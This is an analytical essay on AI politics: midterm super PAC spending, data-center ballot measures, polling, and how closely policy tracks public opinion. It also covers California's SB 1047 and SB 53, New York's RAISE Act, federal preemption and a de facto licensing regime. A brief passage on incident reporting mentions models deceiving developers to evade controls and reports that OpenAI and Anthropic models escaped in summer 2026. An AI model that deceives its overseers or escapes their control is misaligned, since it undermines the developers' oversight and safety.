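Leading the Future, a political network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved, lists the network's main donors as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. Greg Brockman's role links the network to OpenAI, but the couple gave their own money, and the company is not one of these donors.

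Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a related nonprofit, and had given $40 million by the election. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections. The ban has less effect if other donors see that the nonprofit has enough money and give to the super PACs instead.

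Public First's spending is therefore a poor measure of public pressure, even though most of the public also wants stronger rules. The independent researcher Molly White told NPR that the rivalry "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (WYSU, 2026).

Several smaller groups were also active. Guardrails Alliance, with money from AI-industry employees and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, run by Democratic campaign veterans, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Alliance for a Better Future supported Republicans who favor AI. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, campaigned mainly for AI regulation.

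### Why the totals differ

Reports of how much AI groups spent range from about $50 million to $250 million. The largest figure, from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), includes $170 million spent by cryptocurrency groups, which leaves about $80 million for AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a figure of $79 million from White's tracker.

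| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $250 million (White) | Crypto and AI super PACs together |
| $79 million (Stan) | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
| $72.3 million (Gage) | AI super PACs' reported spending for or against candidates, up to November 6 |
| $50.7 million (Sledge) | Leading the Future and Public First, in primaries only |
| About $50 million (Rouhandeh) | Direct spending on candidates up to late October, apparently without some who lost primaries |

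Gage and Rouhandeh disagree about which side spent more. Gage gives $27.9 million for the groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million for those that want more. Rouhandeh gives more than $29 million and $21 million, respectively. He names only two candidates who received over $1 million from groups skeptical of AI, and neither is Alex Bores, a New York Democrat on whom Public First spent many millions. Leaving out Bores would explain much of the gap.

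All of these counts probably miss a good deal of spending. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election, yet its whole side of the debate reported spending only about $28 million on candidates. Some of the roughly $50 million difference must have gone on staff, research and advertisements that did not name a candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes The Intercept's finding that the network moved more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

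### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight took place in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future and Public First spent a combined $21.3 million for and against him, about two-fifths of their spending on all primaries. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Stan's figures add up to more, perhaps because the Public First figure includes allied groups. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

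The side with more money lost, but the result does not show that voters rejected AI regulation. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so people who wanted tougher rules could vote for either man. He was tougher than Bores in one respect, because he supported a moratorium on data centers and Bores did not. In an article reposted by the campaign group Encode AI, the policy writer Dean Ball suggested that Lasher could do the industry more harm than Bores. Ball did not think it crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

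Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about frightening other legislators. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, had built its reputation in 2024 by spending heavily against opponents, and Leading the Future followed its model. But a legislator who watched the Bores race would have learned that writing an AI law can bring $8 million of attacks and even more money in support. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". On election night, Leading the Future did not mention him and said it supported "strong and smart guardrails".

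Voters may not have learned much about AI from this spending. In *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, Curi (2026) found that the two networks had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on television and online advertisements that largely avoided AI. Similarly, Fortune (2026) reported that advertisements from AI and crypto groups in the March Illinois primaries mostly carried promises to fight President Trump and support liberal policies. A candidate who wins with the help of such advertisements may feel grateful to the donors, but the voters have not expressed any view on AI.

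### Why a high win rate can mean nothing

Nearly all the candidates a super PAC backs can win even if its money has no effect, because it can choose candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and ten who each have a 50 percent chance. If its money has no effect, about 44 of the 50 should still win, a success rate of 88 percent. If its money is very effective and raises the chances of the ten from 50 to 60 percent, only one more should win, for a success rate of 90 percent.

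In the ten close races alone, the expected number of wins rises from five to six. That difference is easier to see, but a group with no influence would still win six or more of ten even contests about 38 percent of the time. Contested races are therefore the right ones to compare, but there are usually too few to show whether a group had any influence.

After the election, for example, Fairshake's spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were favored and 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56 percent.

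The AI networks also preferred safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million available. Observers told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. If they were right, public anger had reduced the industry's political spending before the election. Leading the Future may also have wanted to save money for 2028, or to win goodwill at little cost from candidates who were certain to be in Congress.

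### What happened in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The morning after the election, Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands. By November 6, the Democrats' House gains had passed 40. The party won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Any group that supported Democrats or attacked Republicans was therefore likely to look successful.

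Gage names the following results for the AI groups. They are not a complete list of the races in which the groups spent money.

| Group | Got the result it wanted | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Moskowitz (D) | Graham (R), Flint (R), Buckhout (R) |
| Public First, Democratic arm | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | None |
| Public First, Republican arm | Ricketts | De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer |
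| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost | None |
| Tomorrow Together | All six candidates it opposed lost | None |

Someone who knew nothing about AI and guessed that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right about 12 of the 13 candidates in the first three rows. The exception is Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whose opponent was an independent. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks took opposite sides. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, although most of the public would presumably like the network that supported him less than the other one.

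Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, referring to the three Republicans in the table. If Moskowitz's district also counts as competitive, the group won one of four. Either record is what one would expect from a group that backed mostly Republicans in a bad year for the party. If each of the three had a 30 percent chance of winning, all three would lose about a third of the time.

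The perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together is less impressive than it first looks, even though these groups did campaign openly on AI. Both opposed Husted, so the 11 defeats involve ten people, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine had a 75 percent chance of losing, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 8 percent of the time. The true chance was higher, because a national swing moves many races in the same direction. The groups could also pick opponents who already looked vulnerable, which is the same selection problem in reverse.

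The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that he lost to Angela Gonzalez Torres, a challenger from the left who attacked him for accepting help from Leading the Future. The Democratic wave cannot explain this defeat. It is the best single piece of evidence that AI money can lose a politician votes, though a challenger from the left would have criticized Gomez for other things too.

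The Senate race in South Carolina was a bigger test. Darline Graham, a Republican who took over her late brother Lindsey's seat in July, said in an August debate, "We need to build data centers". Leading the Future spent more on her than on anyone else in the general election, between $3.2 million and $4.8 million depending on the count. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and an outside group ran an advertisement saying data centers were "bankrolling her campaign". A New York Times/Siena poll in late October had the two tied at 48 percent in a state that Republicans normally win easily, and Andrews went on to win.

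In this race, voters heard about a clear difference between two candidates, and the money became an argument against the candidate it was meant to help. But Andrews also promised to lower the cost of living, end a war and fix health care. Democrats also won in Kansas and Texas.

Democrats who advertised about data centers tended to do worse than other Democrats, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). One would expect the opposite if data centers had generally lost Republicans votes. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the subject no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to try the message. Researchers could check this by comparing candidates who had similar chances in September, before most of the advertisements ran.

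### Local votes on data centers

Voters could make rules themselves through 41 local ballot measures, most of which proposed to ban data centers, pause their construction or tighten zoning. Gage reports that voters voted against the industry in 40 of the 41, across ten states, with almost 20 of the measures in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, though Reason counts two exceptions. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, placed conditions on data center companies that want tax breaks.

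These places were not typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot after local opponents have organized, often against a particular project. So 40 out of 41 exaggerates how a random American town would vote, though probably not by much. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters, both nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed having a data center built in their community. Most Republicans opposed it too, even though they mostly voted for Republican candidates. The local measures let them oppose a data center without voting for a Democrat.

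The measures hinder companies that need computing power. But a developer can respond by building in another county or paying for its own electricity, and neither changes how it tests a model. Towns have power over land, water and tax breaks, but they cannot demand to see a safety evaluation. If enough towns refused data centers, developers might train models more slowly, which people who fear advanced AI would welcome. Few of the campaigns needed that argument to win.

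State governments have more power than towns. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans all had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms.

### What the 56 percent meant

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called the issue a crucial or major factor in their vote, but sources differ on what the issue was. Gage describes it as "AI and data centers", while Reason and CBS News describe it as AI data centers, which is much narrower. If the narrower description is right, the question gave voters an obvious way to express worry about electricity bills but not about AI causing human extinction.

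The question also let people call several issues crucial. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, pointed out that data centers came last of the five issues in the exit poll. It seems that 23 percent of respondents called them crucial. Merchant, a critic of the industry, replied that almost one in four is very high for an issue this new. Both are right, because Kovacevich is comparing AI with other issues in 2026, while Merchant is comparing it with its own standing in earlier years.

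In an NBC News poll in October, only 3 percent of respondents named data centers as the single most important issue facing the country. Cost of living came first. The two polls are compatible, because someone can think that prices matter most and still hold a data center against a candidate.

Reason argues that anger about data centers is partly anger about the cost of living, because voters mainly fear that data centers will raise electricity prices. If so, the issue is more powerful in an election but less useful for holding developers to account for dangerous models. A politician can satisfy these voters by capping what households pay for electricity, without regulating frontier AI.

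It is also hard to tell how many votes the issue changed. According to CBS News (2026), Ohioans who opposed a data center in their community voted for Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, as did those who thought the economy was bad. Many voters must have belonged to both groups. Knox (2026) reports in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* that voters cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on every issue except immigration. Someone who had already decided to vote against the president's party could sincerely call data centers a major factor afterwards.

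A better question would have asked people whether any issue had led them to vote for someone they would otherwise have rejected, and if so, which one. Even those answers could be unreliable, because people are not very good at explaining their own votes.

### Which party people trusted

In AP-NORC's September poll, neither party had a clear advantage on AI as a whole. Labow reports that 31 percent approved of how the president was handling AI.

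By contrast, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, which released the poll, campaigns against the kind of energy policy that Republicans favor, so it had an interest in the result. The two polls also had different respondents, and one was taken before and the other after a campaign in which Democrats constantly attacked data centers.

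Still, the contrast makes sense, because the parties had given voters a choice on data centers. Newsweek's scorecard rates members of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but scores on AI policy generally were mixed within both parties. Voters who wanted stricter rules for frontier models could not have learned much from a candidate's party and would have had to look up the candidate. Some candidates did stand out. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate seat, wanted a new federal agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who won House seats in California and Colorado, had both written state bills on AI.

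### How each side explained the results

Leading the Future did not concede that voters had rejected its position. It said it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said more bluntly in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Kovacevich's point about the exit poll supports a third view, that AI did not matter much to voters and the industry lost races for other reasons.

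Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its leader, Brad Carson, said, "We showed our might." But most of the Republicans his network supported had lost, so the results are at least as much evidence of the Democratic Party's strength as of the network's. Guardrails Alliance said it aimed to make AI money "politically toxic", and it has the strongest claim to have tested its approach because its advertisements were about AI. Before the election, Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors money in politics, thought the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centers and the prospect of losing their jobs.

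The industry's explanation and its critics' explanation lead to different predictions. If Republicans lost seats because of data centers and AI money, then candidates in both parties are likely to refuse such money in 2028, even in a year without a wave, and those who accept it are likely to do worse than similar candidates who don't. Primaries will be the best test because the candidates share a party.

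New members of Congress will act on their beliefs about why they won without waiting for that evidence, and developers will have to deal with those beliefs for the next two years. A senator who believes Darline Graham lost because of data centers will be wary of the industry whether or not that is true, just as Kennedy acted on his fear of what voters would do over South Vietnam.

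## Whether lawmakers act on public concern

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards. California and New York had already passed laws on frontier AI, but neither law imposes such standards. Government policy in the United States often differs from what majorities want, and political scientists disagree about why.

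### How far policy follows opinion

The simplest test of whether lawmakers act on public opinion is to count how often their decisions match it. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66 percent of the time. Earlier studies that he cites found that specific policies matched majority opinion only about half the time, which is about what random choices between two options would produce.

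The public may get its way only when more powerful people want the same thing, so a match between public opinion and policy does not prove that the public had influence. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a widely cited 2014 article, Gilens and Page tried to separate the public's influence from that of more powerful people. Gilens had collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether Americans favored particular changes in federal policy. For each question, he estimated support among people with middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile of income. He also noted which powerful interest groups took a side and checked whether the change happened within four years.

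The preferences of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. In a model that included all three, middle-income citizens had almost no independent influence. A proposal had about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether a small minority or a large majority of middle-income citizens supported it. When support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, the chance rose from 18 to 45 percent. Interest groups mattered about as much as the affluent. The chance was 16 percent when five groups strongly opposed a proposal and none favored it, and 47 percent when groups strongly favored it.

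Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that they cannot support this result. Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, with a correlation of 0.94 across the policies, so researchers can't easily separate one group's influence from the other's in a statistical model. The estimates depend heavily on how much error the researcher assumes in the survey figures. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien also challenged Gilens and Page in *When do the Rich Win?*. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) quotes Branham and colleagues' finding that the rich and the middle agree more than 90 percent of the time, and that the rich win only slightly more often when they disagree.

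In other work, Gilens had looked only at policies on which two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns showed that this apparent solution can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in each of two sets of data disappears when they are combined. In an invented example, among policies that the rich like more than the poor do, 30 percent pass when 40 percent of the poor are in favor, and 40 percent pass when 60 percent are. Among policies that the rich like less, the figures are 20 and 30 percent, so support from the poor helps in both sets. But policies that the rich like more tend to have less support among the poor, so most of the first set has 40 percent support and most of the second has 60. When the sets are combined, about 30 percent of policies pass at either level of support, as if the poor had no influence.

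When Enns treated the public as a single group, policy followed public opinion about as closely as it followed the positions of business groups. This does not fully answer Gilens. In Political Science Now's *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, a reply to earlier criticism from Enns, Gilens wrote that he had never said ordinary citizens always lose. They often get the policies they want, but perhaps only because wealthier people agree with them. Enns accepts that proposals are more likely to pass when the affluent support them more than other people do. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), an interview about his article, he said that if this is an advantage, it works through a completely different mechanism.

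Neither side measured the influence of the people who matter most in AI policy. Gilens's "affluent" respondents had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, far below the wealth of an AI developer's founder. Enns thinks billionaires and the largest corporations may well have outsized influence that these data cannot detect. If Gilens is right that the public gets the policies it wants mainly when the affluent want them too, the public is in a weak position on AI safety rules, because several large developers have opposed rules that most people say they want.

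### Why salience matters

Business influence also depends on how many voters are paying attention. Culpepper (2010) writes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the closing chapter of a book on corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Politicians have little to lose by accepting what managers tell them about an issue few voters follow, but they risk losing votes if they side with managers against the public once many voters follow it.

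Research on American states suggests the same. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, which covers seven health and immigration policies, builds on an earlier finding that policy matches public opinion more often on salient issues. It adds that states are more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority is large. But according to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), state legislators respond to national politicians as well as constituents, and politically engaged partisans have more influence than other constituents.

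Far more people support AI safety rules than oppose them, but few voters ranked AI among their top issues in the spring of 2026. If Culpepper is right, we would expect companies to do well in disputes over technical safety bills and badly in disputes over data centers, which many voters were following by November.

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared 4.9 million public Twitter posts about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 posts by members of Congress. When the public posted more about AI, members of Congress tended to post more about it afterwards. This held for AI in general and for its economic benefits, but not for its ethical and social risks.

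Congress did not necessarily neglect those risks. By Schiff's counts, about 28 percent of the congressional posts raised ethical issues, compared with 5 percent of the public ones, so much of the interest in Congress must have come from somewhere other than the public posts. Twitter users are also a poor sample of voters, and politicians can post about an issue without committing to act on it. Schiff cautions that his method can only suggest causes.

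### An experiment on legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) provides better causal evidence, from an experiment on legislators. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank that works on AI to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails offered a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest, used for comparison, described only the think tank. The emails also presented AI either as a matter of technological competition or as an ethical issue. Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* describes one of the stories, about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Another story was about competition between the United States and China.

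The researchers recorded whether each office clicked a link to learn more and whether it signed up for or attended a webinar. Offices that received expert information engaged 28 percent more than those that received only background, and offices that received a story engaged 34 percent more. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better. Offices engaged with the ethical emails as much as with the economic ones. Both stories and expert information worked better in states with more professional legislatures and less prior experience of AI.

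These percentages are relative to the comparison group. If a hypothetical 10 in every 100 comparison offices had engaged, about 13 in every 100 would have in each of the other groups. An assistant, rather than the legislator, may have clicked, and nobody checked whether legislators later voted differently or wrote bills. The result helps explain how a case such as a wrongful arrest can get attention in a state capitol. It does not show whether legislators respond to public concern, because no group of offices received an email about what their voters thought. Sending such emails would be an easy experiment to run with current polls on AI.

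### California's veto and the rival polls

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first big American fight over frontier AI. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to adopt safety protocols, undergo audits and certify their compliance. It would also have created a state board to oversee the models and allowed the attorney general to sue. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support.

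Both sides said the public agreed with them, and both had polls.

| Poll of Californians, 2024 | What people read before answering | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August 9–12 | Fines for startups, "state bureaucrats" and lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Dean Ball, September 13–14 | Arguments from both sides, in wording they agreed on | 62% | 25% |

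The first poll came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation. Its question, in *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also the worry that such laws would hit small developers hardest. The second poll told people that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) shows that the poll then described the bill almost entirely by its costs and mentioned none of the dangers it was meant to prevent. The California Chamber of Commerce defended the question in The American Prospect, saying that the wording came directly from the bill.

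The third poll, AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, is the most informative. The institute wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a policy writer who was skeptical of regulating AI. Even in this poll, support depended on what people were considering. Sixty-two percent supported the bill, 54 percent agreed more with its supporters' arguments, and 48 percent sided with its supporters after learning which politicians, scientists and newspapers were on each side.

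Few people follow state bills closely, so pollsters have to explain a bill in a paragraph, and respondents react largely to that paragraph. The joint poll is good evidence that most Californians would have approved of the bill after a fair summary, but weak evidence that many would have minded a veto.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) cites no polls. He objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it "could give the public a false sense of security". He also objected that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Wiener replied that companies building an extremely powerful technology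 would now face no binding restrictions from American policymakers (Michigan Public, 2024).

The veto fits Gilens and Page's account, since most of the big companies got the outcome they wanted and a majority of the public did not. It also fits the simpler possibility that Newsom vetoed the bill for the reasons he gave.

### What Newsom signed a year later

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of AI experts for advice. Wiener based a new bill on their recommendations, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. Newsom signed it as Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

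The law mostly requires large developers to disclose things:

- They must publish a framework on their website that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and apply recognized standards.
- They must publish reports on their frontier models and, as CalMatters explains, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.
- They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
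- They may not punish employees who report serious dangers through the channels that the law protects.

A developer that breaks these rules faces civil penalties. But the law has no equivalent of SB 1047's audits, and it does not make developers liable for a catastrophe.

Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out the largest models. Yet he signed SB 53, which also applies to developers of the largest models, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The bills differed more in how much compliance would cost companies, which suggests that the companies' objections influenced the veto more than Newsom's message implied. In Newsom's defense, a law that targets the wrong models does less damage if it only requires disclosure, and by the time of SB 53 he had an expert report to rely on. Brookings presents disclosure as a way to gather the evidence that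 stricter rules would need.

*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) said that the law would help "build public trust" while encouraging innovation. That phrase treats public opinion as something the law should improve rather than as the reason for passing it. Public concern could still have mattered if it made another veto look risky, though politicians rarely give that kind of reason in a press release.

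### New York follows

Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*, expected SB 53 to become a template for other states unless the federal government overrode it. New York soon used SB 53 as a template. Its legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, co-written by Alex Bores, in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

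Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign the bill. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, had called it unworkable. More than 150 parents signed a letter asking her to leave it unchanged. In December she signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's law. They replaced the ban with disclosure duties and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

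New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports. The law takes effect in January 2027. Hochul justified it by citing California's example and the federal government's failure to act, rather than polls.

In both states, the legislature passed a demanding bill, companies objected, and the governor eventually signed something milder. The public appears to have wanted the stronger version in California, where the joint poll tested it. But without public worry about AI, there might have been no bill at all, and two cases can't show whether that is true.

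### What the public learns from these laws

These laws also affect what the public can learn about AI risk, because they force companies to produce information. The published frameworks are the most useful part for the public, since anyone can read what a developer promised and later compare it with what the developer did. California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that describes precautions it doesn't have takes a legal risk.

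Incident reports, by contrast, go to officials. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or less if someone is in imminent danger of death or injury. The state may pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the public cannot obtain it under California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without names, so readers might learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies were responsible.

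There are good reasons for this secrecy. Publishing a detailed report could help hackers or expose trade secrets, and companies may report more candidly if they know the details won't appear in the news. But without the reports, voters and customers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one. Legislators can if officials share the reports with them, so the public would depend on legislators to ask the right questions.

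The law also defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury or amounts to a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law did not clearly require OpenAI and Anthropic to report their models' escapes in the summer of 2026, which the companies chose to make public.

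California's whistleblower rules address one problem that reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements exposed in 2024. A developer may no longer use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting a serious danger to the authorities. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. But the law protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not public posts like those Jacob Coxon wrote on X when he left Anthropic. An employee who wants protection has to go to one of them first, and the public may never hear about the concern. New York's law adds no whistleblower protection.

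### Washington against the states

While the states were writing these laws, Republican leaders in Washington were trying to stop them through federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies and investors argue that a single national rule would be easier to follow than 50 different ones. Critics reply that Congress was proposing to remove the state rules without replacing them.

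In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that 59 percent of voters opposed the measure. Among Republicans, 50 percent opposed it and 31 percent supported it. Fifty-two percent of voters said the measure made them less likely to support the whole budget bill. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, opposed the ban. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

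The vote matched public opinion, but it could have happened for other reasons. Forty state attorneys general had written to Congress against the ban, and so had 17 Republican governors, who did not want to lose powers of their own. Senators who heard from their own governor had good reason to oppose the ban even if they had never seen a poll. This is the coincidence that Gilens described, in which the public gets what it wants when influential groups want the same thing.

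Polls on who should regulate AI also depend on the options:

- In Rosenblatt's poll, Californians preferred federal to state policy by 51 percent to 25.
- In the joint AIPI poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34 percent thought only the federal government should regulate AI.
- In the Common Sense Media poll, which let people choose both, 73 percent did.

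These answers are compatible because someone can prefer a national law and still want a state law until there is one. Support for federal regulation therefore doesn't imply support for blocking state laws.

Late in 2025, Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption, this time as part of the annual defense bill, and failed. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that the department considered too burdensome, and it put some broadband funding at risk for states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law that would override many state rules. The super PAC network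 Leading the Future spent heavily that year on candidates who might vote for such a law.

### A voluntary framework that may not be voluntary

By October 2026, most American voters thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and they wanted new regulations, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

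Voters had given Congress little guidance on what to do about AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78 percent rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI at six or higher, and 48 percent gave it a ten. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". More than half of the others chose a partnership, either between countries or between government and companies. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 63 percent of Americans said that regulators did not understand new technologies well enough to regulate them. Legislators can therefore vote against almost any particular bill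 and still claim to respect public opinion.

The federal government had begun to involve itself in releases of frontier models. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. Yet on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

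An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the system works as licensing in practice. Under licensing, a company needs permission to do something and faces consequences if it goes ahead without it. No rule requires an AI developer to get permission to release a model, but a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for weeks will hesitate to refuse a request from the same government.

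The case against calling it licensing is that one use of export controls and one request do not amount to a system. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign rivals, so officials might have used them even without a testing framework. If a developer declined to share a model and released it without consequences, that would help show that the framework is voluntary in practice as well as in name.

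The secrecy matters more for public accountability than the label. A licensing law would normally set out what a company has to prove, how long officials may take and how the company can appeal, and it might also let outsiders learn why a model passed. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Developers may therefore be answering to someone, as Bovens's definition requires, but voters cannot tell whether officials are asking about catastrophic risk, competition with China or something else. Some of the people who told Reuters/Ipsos that the government was not taking AI seriously may not have known what it was doing.

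Voters are also unlikely to have brought about the framework. The order came in June, before the September warnings and before AI rose on the public's list of priorities in the autumn.

### Public opinion and the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further than the American state laws. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. The public had a small but visible part in writing the act. When the European Commission consulted on its plans in 2020, 406 of the 1,215 responses came from individuals and 352 from businesses. In June 2023, the European Parliament said that its version of the act responded to proposals from the Conference on the Future of Europe, a series of debates that included panels of randomly chosen citizens. Both exercises are much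 harder to connect to the rules on frontier AI, which lawmakers added after the Commission published its draft in 2021. ChatGPT's sudden fame helped make those rules a higher priority, and France, Germany and Italy then argued for letting developers of such models regulate themselves. The citizens' panels had asked for human oversight and transparency in general terms, which left governments and companies to argue over what developers would have to do.

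## Courts, customers, investors and evaluators: what makes companies change

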